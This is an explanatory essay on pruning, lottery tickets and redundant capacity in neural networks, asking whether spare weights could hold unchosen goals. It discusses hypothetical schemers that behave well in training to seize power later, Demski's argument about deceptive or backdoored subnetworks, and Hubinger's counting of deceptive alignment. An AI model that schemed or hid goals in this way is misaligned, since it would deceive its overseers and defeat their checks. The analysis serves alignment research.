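# Redundant and prunable capacity in large neural networks, and whether it could hold unintended goals

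## What pruning shows and why it bears on a model's goals

Pruning is the deletion of parts of a neural network, usually after training, so that it needs less memory and computation. Engineers have done it since around 1990, and they have repeatedly found that they can often remove half of a trained network, sometimes nine tenths, with little change in its score on a standard test. This helps them fit models onto phones, but it is less clearly good news for people who worry about what large AI models might do outside the test. If most of a network can be removed without changing the score, then the score is weak evidence about what most of the network does. This raises the question of whether training might leave something in the removable part that nobody chose, possibly even a goal.

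### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, into output numbers, such as a score for each possible label or next word. Neurons do the calculation. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a neuron "fires" on an input when its output is above zero. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and large networks have millions or billions of them. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, which is widely used in image classifiers, each neuron covers a small patch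 of the picture and many neurons share the same weights.

Training starts from random weights and a pile of examples. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's answers are on those examples; lower is better. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and does this over and over. Weight decay adds a second pull, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step:

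new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss) − η × λ × old weight

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. A weight that helps lower the loss keeps its size because the gradient offsets the decay. A weight that doesn't affect the loss has no gradient to offset the decay, so it shrinks towards zero.

### Choosing what to delete

The simplest rule is to delete the smallest weights, on the reasoning that a number close to zero contributes little to any sum. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to improve on it. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories on the reading of handwritten digits, and they defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the loss that its deletion causes. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would take far too long, so they estimated the change from the shape of the loss around the trained network. For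 a small move in one weight,

change in loss ≈ slope × move + ½ × curvature × move²

where the curvature describes how sharply the loss bends upward as the weight moves away from its trained value. Once training has converged, the network sits at the bottom of a valley and the slope is zero. Deleting a weight u means moving it by −u. What remains is the saliency:

s = h·u² / 2

with h for the curvature. A weight of 1.0 with a curvature of 0.5 has a saliency of 0.25, and a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 has a saliency of 1.0, so here the rule deletes the larger weight first. The recipe is to train, compute the saliencies, delete some of the lowest, train again and repeat.

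The formula assumes that deleting several weights together raises the loss by the sum of what deleting each alone would add. This fails when two weights do the same job, because deleting either one has little effect but deleting both does real damage. In their digit network, the predicted loss matched the actual loss until about 30% of the weights were gone, then diverged from it, in part for this reason. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included the interactions between weights that the formula ignores, and reported that both deleting the smallest weights and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong ones.

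Engineers can also remove whole units, such as neurons, the filters of a convolutional layer, entire layers, or the attention heads that language models use to carry information from one place in a text to another. On ordinary hardware, this brings more benefit than setting scattered weights to zero, but removing a neuron removes all its weights, including useful ones. Whatever the unit, scores only rank the candidates and don't determine how many to remove. *Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating how many to keep from the scores. The method divides each score by the total, squares the results, adds them up and takes the reciprocal. Four equal scores give four, so everything stays; if one score is much larger than the rest, the result is close to one. In tests on image classifiers and on the attention heads of the small language model GPT-2, performance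 began to suffer at about the point where fewer than this number were kept.

Quantization and distillation, two other ways of shrinking a model, often accompany pruning. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits and leaves the connections in place. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) pruned networks, then quantized them, then applied a final coding step, and together these stages cut storage by 35 to 49 times without loss of accuracy. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the outputs of the old one. Of the three methods, only pruning identifies particular parts that the original network can do without and so gives direct evidence of what those parts were for.

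### Two results

Le Cun and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights on some 9,300 images, many of them from handwritten zip codes. After they deleted up to 1,500 of the weights, about 60%, and retrained the network, its error stayed almost the same on both the training and test images. Deleting weights at random raised the error so much that they could not draw its curve on the same scale. They also removed the second-to-last layer of an older network, which held half of its 10,000 weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by half on the test images. Yet the network classified slightly more test digits correctly than before, so the layer seemed important by squared error but not by classification accuracy.

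That is why surplus capacity, the part of a network that can go with little loss, always needs a test attached to it.

A quarter of a century later, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) did the same at scale in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold, retrained the rest, and repeated the process. They used AlexNet and VGG-16, two well-known image classifiers, on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses.

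| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Top-5 error before | Top-5 error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 6.7 million | 19.73% | 19.67% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 11.32% | 10.88% |

Han and colleagues removed almost nine tenths of AlexNet's connections without increasing its error. Some of the removed weights had been contributing to the network's performance, though, and retraining let the remaining weights compensate. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of the connections before the error rose. Before pruning, almost all the weights in AlexNet's first fully connected layer lay between −0.015 and 0.015. After pruning and retraining, the remaining weights had spread out to about ±0.025.

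The surplus weights were also spread unevenly across the layers. AlexNet has 59 of its 61 million weights in three fully connected layers, and pruning cut the two largest of those to 9% of their original size. The first convolutional layer, which processes the raw image, kept 84% of its weights. Much of the ninefold saving therefore reflects one style of network design. It would be rash to apply the figure to language models, which are built differently and are usually pruned without retraining because retraining costs too much.

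A network that is small from the start may do worse than one pruned to a small size. Han and colleagues compared their pruned AlexNet with a version that simply had smaller layers, with 13.8 million weights in total. That version had twice as many weights as the pruned one, but its first guess was wrong about four percentage points more often. The extra weights seem to help during training, even if many can be removed afterwards. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) attributes this to luck in the starting weights.

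### The counting argument

The worry about goals comes from a different literature. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to protect or advance a different goal later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for a model that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs, and examines a four-step argument that training will tend to produce such models. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in each session.

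1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to value those gold coins, or something so close to them that pursuing it brings in the same coins, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A model that values paperclips over all time has a reason to collect the coins now, and so does one that values staples, or happiness, as long as good behaviour in training really is a good route to power later.
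3. In this sense more schemers than non-schemers would do well in training.
4. Other things equal, then, we should expect training to select a schemer.

An earlier essay, *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, also frames the question as how likely a model is to be deceptive if it is drawn at random from those that optimize for the training objective.

Carlsmith does not accept the last step as it stands, because it assumes that training picks at random, with equal odds, among all the models that score well. Training may favour one kind over another, just as people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. He offers a toy calculation: even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent only halved the remaining candidates, a hundred extra steps would make up the difference, a small number in a large training run.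 He still accepts a looser version of the argument, which he calls "hazy". There seem to be many ways to end up a schemer, so without a strong reason why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves real weight.

These four steps depend on the number of goals, not on weights, but spare weights still bear on the argument in two ways. First, a goal and the reasoning that serves it take up weights, and Carlsmith observes elsewhere in his report that this should matter most when a model has little capacity to spare. In a network with plenty of spare weights, an extra goal displaces little that the network needs, so there is less pressure in training to remove it. But spare weights also reduce a schemer's supposed advantage, which is that it can have a simpler goal and use the saved weights to earn reward.

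The other way depends on how many networks fit the training data. If the data leave most of the weights open, many different networks fit equally well, and some of them might be schemers. A commenter under *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a forum post summarizing a worry of the alignment researcher Abram Demski, makes the argument about subnetworks. Suppose training discards the subnetworks that score badly and picks at random among the rest. If more of the remaining subnetworks are deceptive than aligned, we should expect deception. Another reply in the thread points out that a rock, regarded as a big enough mixture of computations, also "contains" deceptive agents. We can therefore learn little from the number of networks that could have fitted the data until we know what the spare weights do.

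### Three neurons that a test does not miss

A very small network, a mail filter with two inputs and four neurons, shows the difference. The input Link is 1 if a message contains a link and 0 if not, and Known is 1 if the sender is in the address book and 0 if not. Each neuron outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The filter multiplies each output by its weight in the last column, adds the results and flags the message if the total is above zero.

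| Neuron | Its sum | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Link | +1 |
| Twin | Link | +1 |
| Silent neuron | −Link − Known − 1 | +1 |
| Exception | Link + Known − 1 | −3 |

The engineers test the filter on three kinds of message and happen to have no example of a link from a known sender.

| Message | In the test? | Whole network | Without the twin | Without the silent neuron | Without the exception |
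|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, stranger | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Link, stranger | yes | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| No link, known sender | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Link, known sender | no | pass | pass | pass | **flag** |

The filter keeps its perfect test score after any one of the three deletions, or all three at once. The detector alone passes the test, so three quarters of the neurons are surplus by that measure. But the deletions affect the filter differently. The twin is *duplicate* structure, a part that computes what another part already computes, so either can be removed. (Removing it lowers the total for a link from a stranger from 2 to 1, which is still a flag; doubling the detector's weight would restore the 2.) The silent neuron is *idle* structure. Its sum never exceeds −1, so it never affects the output. The exception neuron is *dormant* structure.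 It does nothing on the tested messages but changes the answer on others, so without it the filter starts to flag links from friends.

In this case the dormant neuron encodes a sensible courtesy, but the same arithmetic would also work for a harmful behavior, and the test could not distinguish the two.

The two rules for deletion also treat the exception differently. If the training messages also lacked links from known senders, the curvature for the exception's weights is zero, because Le Cun and colleagues' formula for a weight's curvature contains the squared output of the neuron it comes from, averaged over the training examples. The saliency is therefore zero, and deletion by saliency would remove the exception among the first things. Deletion by size would keep its weight to the output, which at 3 is the largest in that column.

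If no training message ever made the exception fire, gradient descent never changed its weights, and only weight decay did. Han and colleagues describe the same thing in neurons that pruning has cut off from their inputs or outputs. The loss no longer affects the remaining weights of those neurons, and regularization, which acts like weight decay, drives them to zero. Dormant structure that does something elaborate therefore needs an origin, most plausibly training examples of a kind that the test left out. Without one, it is likely to be residue. In the same experiments, pruning a digit classifier cut most heavily into the weights from the edges of the picture, because the digits sit in the middle. Those weights would have changed the sums for a digit written in a corner, so they were strictly dormant, but nobody would suppose that they held a skill.

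The differences matter a good deal for the counting argument. An idle weight can take any value, which increases the number of networks that fit the data without changing the ratio of honest networks to scheming ones. A spare copy of a function is a second implementation of the same behaviour. Dormant structure, however, can make two networks with the same test score behave differently outside the test. We can therefore infer little about unintended goals from the number of removable weights until we know how much of the surplus in large networks is dormant, what training puts there, and whether a goal would have to be there.

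Some people think the surplus capacity is room where training could leave goals that nobody chose. Others think it is mostly spare copies of a single solution, which make a network more robust without adding other functions. Still others doubt that there is much surplus, and think most of the removable weights matter on inputs and measures that the usual tests leave out.

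## The view that spare capacity leaves room for unchosen goals

The case for this view begins with pruning experiments on image classifiers. Researchers who prune a trained network often find a small part of it that could have learned the task alone. If that holds in general, training a large network may largely consist of picking out a part that happened to have good starting weights. A large random network would contain many such parts, and some of them might develop into something nobody chose.

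### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Engineers used to find that if they gave a pruned network's surviving weights new random values and retrained it, the network learned slowly and ended up worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin instead returned each surviving weight to the value it had before training began. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Give a network random starting weights, θ₀, and keep a copy of them.
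2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights. Record the survivors in a mask m, a list with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each that goes.
4. Rewind the survivors to their values in θ₀ and train this smaller network by itself.

The smaller network starts from m ⊙ θ₀, the entry-by-entry product of the mask m and the starting weights θ₀, which sets deleted weights to zero and leaves the rest at their starting values. If it matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps than the full network needs, it is a winning ticket. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, every densely connected network with random starting weights contains a winning ticket with far fewer weights than the full network.

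Frankle and Carbin mostly repeated the cycle many times. Their smallest network, Lenet, classifies handwritten digits and has 266,000 weights, and they deleted about a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. After seven rounds, 21.1% of the weights remained, and the ticket reached its lowest loss on held-back pictures 38% sooner than the full network. After fifteen rounds, the ticket had 3.6% of the weights, fewer than 10,000, and still did as well as the original. Three convolutional networks showed larger gains on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

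| Network | Weights | Largest gain in test accuracy | Share of weights left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet (digits) | 266,000 | just over 0.3 points | 13.5% |
| Conv-2 (photographs) | 4.3 million | 3.4 points | 4.6% |
| Conv-4 (photographs) | 2.4 million | 3.5 points | 11.1% |
| Conv-6 (photographs) | 1.7 million | 3.3 points | 26.4% |

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested whether the starting values mattered, or only the pattern of connections, by keeping each pruned network's connections and giving them new random weights. Lenet's accuracy then fell below the original network's with 21.1% of the weights left, whereas pruned networks reset to their original starting values did not fall below it until 2.9% were left. The pattern alone did help in the convolutional networks, where moderately pruned networks with new random weights kept their accuracy or even improved a little.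 With heavier pruning, only the original starting values worked.

Frankle and Carbin also suggested, in what they called an untested conjecture, that gradient descent on the full network may work by finding and training a well-initialized subset of the weights. Large networks would then train better than small ones because they contain more subnetworks that might start well. Worries about unchosen goals depend much more on this conjecture than on the experiments. The experiments show that a good subnetwork exists and that pruning can uncover it after training, but they don't show whether ordinary training works by finding it.

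### Subnetworks that work without training

Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ticket needs any training. They deleted some of a network's random weights and left the rest unchanged, choosing which to keep based on a trained copy of the network. The resulting network correctly classified up to 86% of handwritten digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would get 10%. When they used gradient descent to choose which weights to keep, the figures rose to 95.3% and 65.4%.

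Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) took this further in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*. They gave every weight a score, kept the weights with the highest scores, and used gradient descent to adjust the scores but never the weights. Inside an untrained Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, they found a subnetwork that did as well on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller classifier of the same family. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that can do the task, and that deleting the other weights is enough to obtain it.

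Malach and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this, showing that for any target network with weights of limited size, a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same thing. Their random network had to be much larger than the target. Pensia and colleagues (2020) showed that it need only be about twice as deep as the target, and wider by a factthat grows with the logarithm of the target's size.

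Each weight in the target network can be approximated by adding up several random weights. Suppose the target weight is 0.46, and in its place the random network has 0.61, −0.34, 0.18, −0.75 and 0.40. Keeping the first three and deleting the other two gives a sum of 0.45. Five numbers have only 32 subsets, but twenty have more than a million, and each additional number roughly halves the expected error. A modest number of spare random weights for each target weight is therefore enough to approximate the target closely.

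Here, searching for a mask replaces ordinary training. A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, and all its information about digits or photographs comes from the choice of mask.

### Demski's argument

Abram Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, drew a worrying consequence from some versions of the hypothesis. His argument runs as follows.

1. Call the training regime that we actually use T.
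2. Someone clever enough could design another regime, T′, that trains the network to do the same or nearly the same on T's examples, but to do something malign on certain other inputs.
3. If training works by finding a ticket in the starting weights, the ticket that T′ would find is already there when we train on T.
4. That ticket performs well on T, so nothing in T would weed it out, and training on T may find it quite easily. There may then be a good chance of ending up with a network that behaves as if we had trained it on T′.

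Step 2 is the safest of these. Attackers can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input, by adding doctored examples to the training data. Demski suspected when he wrote that research on such attacks existed, and a reader then pointed him to it. For the mail filter, T′ would add the missing kind of message, those containing links from known senders, labelled however the attacker likes.

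Demski first came up with the argument as an objection to one version of the lottery ticket hypothesis. He thought the conclusion was rather silly, because the mere possibility of T′ didn't seem like enough reason to expect a network trained on T to turn against its developers. By the time he published the argument, he was no longer sure the conclusion was silly.

He wanted to question safety plans based on the assumption that an untrained network is harmless. These plans aim to show that each step of training keeps the network harmless, so the finished model must be harmless too. They tend to focus on the training steps and include little about the starting point, perhaps because a random network seems too disorganized to deceive anyone. If the random weights already contain deceptive circuits, the starting assumption is false.

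In the discussion under the post, Demski gave a version that depends less on the details of lottery tickets, which he called the ensemble learning hypothesis. In this view, big networks "basically work as a big ensemble of hypotheses", and learning sorts through them to find a good one. A network that could learn either honest or deceptive behaviour would have to be big enough to represent both, and both would be present in its random starting weights. He admitted the argument was a bit sloppy. Spare capacity matters in this argument because the weights beyond what one solution needs make room for rival hypotheses.

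A rival hypothesis could amount to a goal, and not just an odd response to odd inputs, in a system that stores its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to act. Demski considers such systems elsewhere in the post. A system like this can improve its training score by learning more about the world while its goal stays wrong, and once it knows enough it can become a schemer. Demski also argues that a system with no stored goal might misbehave in one situation, but we would have little reason to expect it to misbehave in others, particularly in the same direction. Unlike the exception neuron in the mail filter, a stored goal could direct behavior in many situations that nobody tested.

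### Whether training finds the bad ticket or makes it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who is now known for his forecasts of AI progress, offered two objections in the comments.

He suggested that harmless tickets might outnumber the bad one. A network's output is a sum of contributions from many parts, so a hundred parts that favour one answer can outweigh a single part that favours another, even if the single part scored just as well in training. Demski accepted that this could work if somebody did the mathematics for a particular safety plan. He added that a training method that relies on having no deception at all would still have a problem, because there would be some.

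Kokotajlo's other objection was that T′ may make the bad ticket rather than find it. He compared this to brainwashing. Perhaps someone could brainwash you to murder people on hearing a code word and otherwise behave exactly as you do now. In a sense, the "ticket" for this is already inside you, but the ticket is just you, and you will not murder anyone at the code word, because nobody has brainwashed you. The mail filter fits this description. Before training, the neuron that will become the exception has random weights, and examples of links from known senders could turn it into almost anything, but T has no such examples.

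This objection is the more damaging of the two, and Demski agreed that it was in line with the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would ease his concern. Frankle and Carbin's tickets are subnetworks that can learn a task. They cannot do it yet, and their training data still determine what they learn. He thought the objection worked less well against a rival idea called the tangent space hypothesis, due to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. On this account the weights of a very large network move so little in training that the finished network is close to a simple linear adjustment of the starting one:

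f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · (slope of f with respect to the weights at θ₀)

Here x is the input and Δθ is the total change in the weights. The starting weights determine the slopes, and therefore which functions a small adjustment can reach. If training may end at any of those functions that fit the data, the result is again a random pick among functions that score well, which is why some people found this hypothesis scarier than the lottery ticket hypothesis. However, it is an approximation for very wide networks, and researchers have found that it can do noticeably worse than ordinary training even on simple networks.

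Another commenter doubted that a trace of deception at the start would matter, arguing that a model has to be fairly good at deceiving before deception lowers its loss. The commenter thought that while the deceptive part is still weak, there should be small updates that reduce the loss without strengthening that part. Demski replied that training methods will differ on this, and that anyone who argues from a safe starting point has to address it.

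### Tickets in larger networks

Frankle and Carbin worked with fairly small networks, and in the deeper ones they found tickets at high learning rates only if they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The original procedure stopped working with larger networks. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) describes the revision that Frankle and others made in 2020. Researchers first train the whole network for a few hundred steps and save the weights. They then train to the end, delete the smallest fifth of the weights, rewind the rest to their saved values and repeat. Rewinding to the initial random weights instead doesn't yield subnetworks that match the full network, and Paul and colleagues write that such subnetworks are not known to exist at initialization in general.

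They tested this on three image classifiers of increasing depth. When they rewound to the random start, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted more weights. When they rewound to step 400 on CIFAR-10, or step 800 on two harder image datasets, the subnetworks performed as well as the full network over a wide range of sizes. For comparison, Frankle and Carbin had trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 for 30,000 steps.

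The choice of data matters a good deal during those few hundred steps. Paul and colleagues could do the early training on a small random share of the pictures, between 4% and 28% depending on the dataset, without making the starting point worse. Using only the easiest pictures halved the number of steps needed, while using the hardest ones made the starting point worse. When they scrambled some of the labels, random pictures no longer worked well, but easy ones still did.

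This counts against step 3 of Demski's argument, at least for image classifiers of this size. The ticket that pruning recovers isn't present in the random weights, and early training helps to create it, much as Kokotajlo proposed. But the worry remains, because T and T′ share most of their examples. The first 400 steps would look nearly the same under either, and a network trained on T for those steps may be just as ready to learn from T′. The argument could then be restated with a starting point a few hundred steps into training. It would lose the claim that deception is present before any training, but a safety plan still couldn't assume that its starting point was clean.

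Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, view the original hypothesis more favorably and think that experiments and theory together strongly indicate that it holds. They base this partly on proofs about random networks, which establish that a good subnetwork exists whether or not pruning can find it. They also note that the pruning procedure is highly sensitive to training settings and has not become a practical method. They quote Frankle, who said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area. None of this work shows whether a large language model learns by selecting among tickets.

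The proofs support step 3 in a sense, since they guarantee that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork for the behaviour T′ would produce. But they guarantee this for every target, so the same network also contains subnetworks that behave honestly, fail harmlessly, or output nonsense on certain inputs. If T leaves twenty yes-or-no questions open, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to answer them all, and each has its own T′ and its own subnetwork. Demski's four steps apply equally well to each. They cannot all be likely outcomes, so the presence of a ticket is no evidence that it is a likely one. Step 4 would have to establish that, and T gives no more grounds for arriving at the malign ticket than for rejecting it.

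### Counting settings instead of functions

Judging the odds requires some way to weigh the candidates. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, begins by observing that a deceptive model and an aligned one behave identically in training, so the training data doesn't favour either. The outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions more often than at others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger illustrates this with a classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another, then tested with the colours swapped. Colour and shape both fit the training pictures perfectly, yet the trained network consistently classifies by colour.

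Hubinger argues that the number of different behaviours of each type that fit the data is the wrong thing to count when weighing the candidates. He made the point in a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). The essay objects that, by the reasoning behind the counting argument, networks should also memorize their training data and learn nothing general.

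His example is a set of points on a straight line. A network could learn the line, or it could memorize the points and do anything elsewhere. There is only one line but a vast number of ways to memorize, so counting functions (complete input-to-output behaviours) favours memorizing. But real networks generally learn the line. Hubinger's answer is to count parameter settings, or algorithms, instead, of which a great many can produce the same function.

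Suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1. Learning the line requires particular values for 20 weights, and the other 80 can be anything because they do nothing. Memorizing the points takes 60 weights, and the other 40 determine what the network does between the points.

| Solution | Weights with required values | Functions | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the line | 20 | 1 | 2^80 |
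| Memorize the points | 60 | 2^40 | 2^40 |

Functions that memorize outnumber the line by about a trillion to one, but weight settings that produce the line outnumber those that memorize by about the same ratio, because of the 80 idle weights. When we count settings, surplus capacity therefore favours whichever solution needs the least of the network. This is almost the opposite of the idea that spare capacity fills up with elaborate extras.

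A count of settings is useful only if training resembles a random draw among the settings that fit the data. In a talk, Hubinger cited some evidence that it does. Mingard and others compared how often gradient descent arrives at a particular solution with how often one would find it by repeatedly drawing random starting weights and keeping only the draws that performed well. The two frequencies were fairly similar. Other evidence suggests that the route training takes matters too. When researchers trained copies of BERT, a language model, further on identical data, some copies handled new kinds of text in completely different ways. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the route matters little, but thought either view could be right.

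### Honest and scheming goals in binary weights

The same method applies to goals. Keep the binary weights and let the network have N of them. Both an honest model and a schemer need to understand the world and to plan, and suppose this takes c weights with particular values. An honest goal pins a further g weights, meaning that they must take particular values for the goal to be there. The machinery of scheming pins s weights. Everything else is free, so

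honest settings = 2^(N − c − g)

scheming settings = 2^(N − c − s)

schemers per honest model = 2^(g − s)

With c = 50, g = 30 and s = 20, schemers outnumber honest models by 2^10, or 1,024 to one, whatever the size of the network.

| Weights in the network | Honest settings | Scheming settings | Schemers per honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^20 | 2^30 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 2^920 | 2^930 | 1,024 |
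| 1,000,000 | 2^999,920 | 2^999,930 | 1,024 |

The network's total size cancels because the extra weights are idle. If scheming took 30 weights and the honest goal 20, honest models would outnumber scheming ones by 1,024 to one, whatever the network's size. An argument for or against scheming on these lines therefore depends on g and s, not on how much pruning can remove.

Scheming could pin fewer weights than honesty, even though a schemer also needs a goal of its own, because many different goals would work. In his comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger separates what every schemer needs from what gives a schemer its particular goal. Suppose the machinery of long-term scheming takes 20 weights, and another 40 specify the goal, such as paperclips or staples. A paperclip schemer then pins 60 weights beyond the shared 50, against 30 for the honest model,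 and is about a billion times rarer. But the 40 goal weights can take about a trillion values. If every value gives a workable long-term goal, schemers of all kinds together are 1,024 times as common as honest models. Hubinger suspects that even a single scheming goal may be simpler than the honest one, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

The argument does need several other assumptions. Most of those trillion patterns might be gibberish that no model could pursue, and if only one in 1,024 were a usable goal, the advantage would be gone. A commenter also pointed out that Hubinger allows for only one goal that scores well without scheming, when there could be many, such as close stand-ins for the reward that happen to go along with it throughout training. If there were 1,024 of them at 30 weights each, the two sides would be equal. Hubinger agreed and said that he had chosen the simplest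 model he could. This objection is less reassuring about unchosen goals in general, because a stand-in for the reward is itself a goal that nobody chose, even though a model that has one isn't scheming.

The value of s is also open to dispute. Hubinger assumed that schemers and honest models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so only their goals differ. Carlsmith, in the same discussion, thought that the extra reasoning scheming requires matters more than the simpler goal it allows. A schemer has to work out repeatedly that good behaviour serves its purposes, and if that takes eleven more weights in this example, honest models have the advantage.

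Hubinger does give one reason why size could matter. He thinks larger networks favour simple solutions more strongly, because they have room for algorithms that are short to describe but take a lot of computation to run, which a small network may not have room for. If scheming is such an algorithm, simple to describe but requiring a lot of reasoning, then extra capacity would remove an obstacle to it. This is probably the best remaining argument that spare capacity helps schemers, but it depends on how large networks trade simplicity against computation, and Hubinger presents it as his opinion.

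The arithmetic also assumes that each part has a fixed place in the network, with a set number of weights for the world model, for planning and for the goal. Hubinger says this "isn't a very realistic" assumption. In a real network, the neurons of a layer can trade places, along with their weights, without changing the output. A part can therefore turn up in many places, and the number of places depends on its size. Among 100 weights there are 4,950 ways to choose two and 161,700 ways to choose three, about 33 times as many. Among 10,000 weights there are about 3,300 times as many ways to choose three as two. Pinning a third weight still halves the number of settings for each place, but it multiplies the number of places by far more than two.

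If parts could sit anywhere, size would no longer cancel, and a larger network would shift the count towards whichever part needs more weights, in this example the honest goal. This doesn't show much either, because the sum counts a network several times if it contains the same part in several places. In a big enough network, nearly every random setting of the weights would contain both parts somewhere, as in the proofs about random networks, so the count would no longer show which part determines what the model does. Hubinger says he would be happy to run the argument over the real weights of real networks, but that nobody understands them well enough yet to do it properly.

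## The view that the surplus is copies of one solution

The counts of weight settings assumed that any weight a solution doesn't need can take any value. Experiments on wide image classifiers suggest that training often instead fills the extra capacity with more copies of features it has already found. If surplus capacity is generally like this, a network survives heavy pruning because the remaining parts still hold the whole solution. In that case, the deleted parts held nothing that the rest lacked, so they held no separate goal.

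### Copies in the last layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for copies in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, the layer whose outputs the network combines into a score for each label. They made this layer much wider than the task required. After training, they kept a random group of its neurons, set the outputs of the rest to zero and measured the error without retraining. They did this for 500 random groups of each size.

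They did this on three tasks. A small fully connected network had to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two versions of Wide ResNet-28, a convolutional network, had to sort the photographs of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Very small groups of neurons did badly, and each added neuron helped a lot. Above a critical size, the test error followed a simple rule:

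error with n neurons ≈ E + c / √n

Here E is the error of an ensemble of twenty of the widest networks, and c is a constant that depends on the task. Using four times as many neurons halves the gap between the error and E. Averaging repeated measurements reduces error in the same way. If one thermometer reading is typically off by one degree, the average of four independent readings is typically off by half a degree. Doimo and colleagues infer that the neurons work like many slightly noisy readings of the same few features. A random group of neurons from a wide network also did about as well as a complete network of that smaller width.

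They call a group above the critical size a clone.

| Task | Neurons in the last layer | Neurons in a clone | Clones that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

The last column is the second divided by the third. An appendix to the paper gives the clone sizes for the two sets of photographs as 64 and 128, so all these figures are rough.

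A clone by itself classifies nearly all the training pictures correctly, and it contains almost all the information in the rest of the layer. Doimo and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the whole layer's outputs from those of one group of neurons, and when the group was above the critical size, the map explained nearly all the variation. This is possible because the layer's activity varies in few independent ways, about 2 for the digits, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100. When the group was too small, the map's small remaining errors were correlated across neurons, because the group lacked features that several of the missing neurons shared. Above the critical size the correlation fell almost to zero, which left only noise.

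These clones differ from the twin neurons in the mail filter because no neuron has an exact double. Every feature is spread thinly over the whole layer, so any hundred or so neurons are enough.

The reconstruction is strong evidence that the extra neurons add no information about ordinary pictures, but weaker evidence about anything that ordinary pictures don't activate. The measure weights each neuron by how much its output varies, so a neuron that stays silent on the pictures gets no weight. A layer could contain something like the mail filter's exception neuron and still score well.

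### The two conditions

Clones formed only when Doimo and colleagues trained with weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on its training data.

When the same Wide ResNet-28 was trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the gap no longer shrank as one over the square root of the group size, and the leftover errors stayed correlated throughout training. DenseNet-40, another convolutional network, gave a similar result.

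With weight decay, the correlations fell gradually until about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the full network reached zero training error. Over roughly the next 20 epochs, groups of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the full network's test error fell slightly. If training had stopped while the training error was still close to the test error, the groups would not have become independent copies.

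Doimo and colleagues found no clones in a network that couldn't fit its training data. They widened ResNet-50 until its last layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number, but it still misclassified about 8% of the ImageNet training images. Even 4,096 of those neurons could not reconstruct the whole layer. The researchers conclude that 8,192 neurons are too few to store the features needed for ImageNet more than once.

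Language models are in much the same position as the ImageNet network. The beginning of a sentence rarely determines the next word, so a model trained on a huge body of text never predicts that text perfectly. If the second condition holds for language models too, we shouldn't expect their last layers to divide into complete copies.

The width of the other layers also matters. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow network, its test error stayed about the same. When they widened the other layers and kept the last one at 128 neurons, clones formed, and about 16 neurons were enough to form one.

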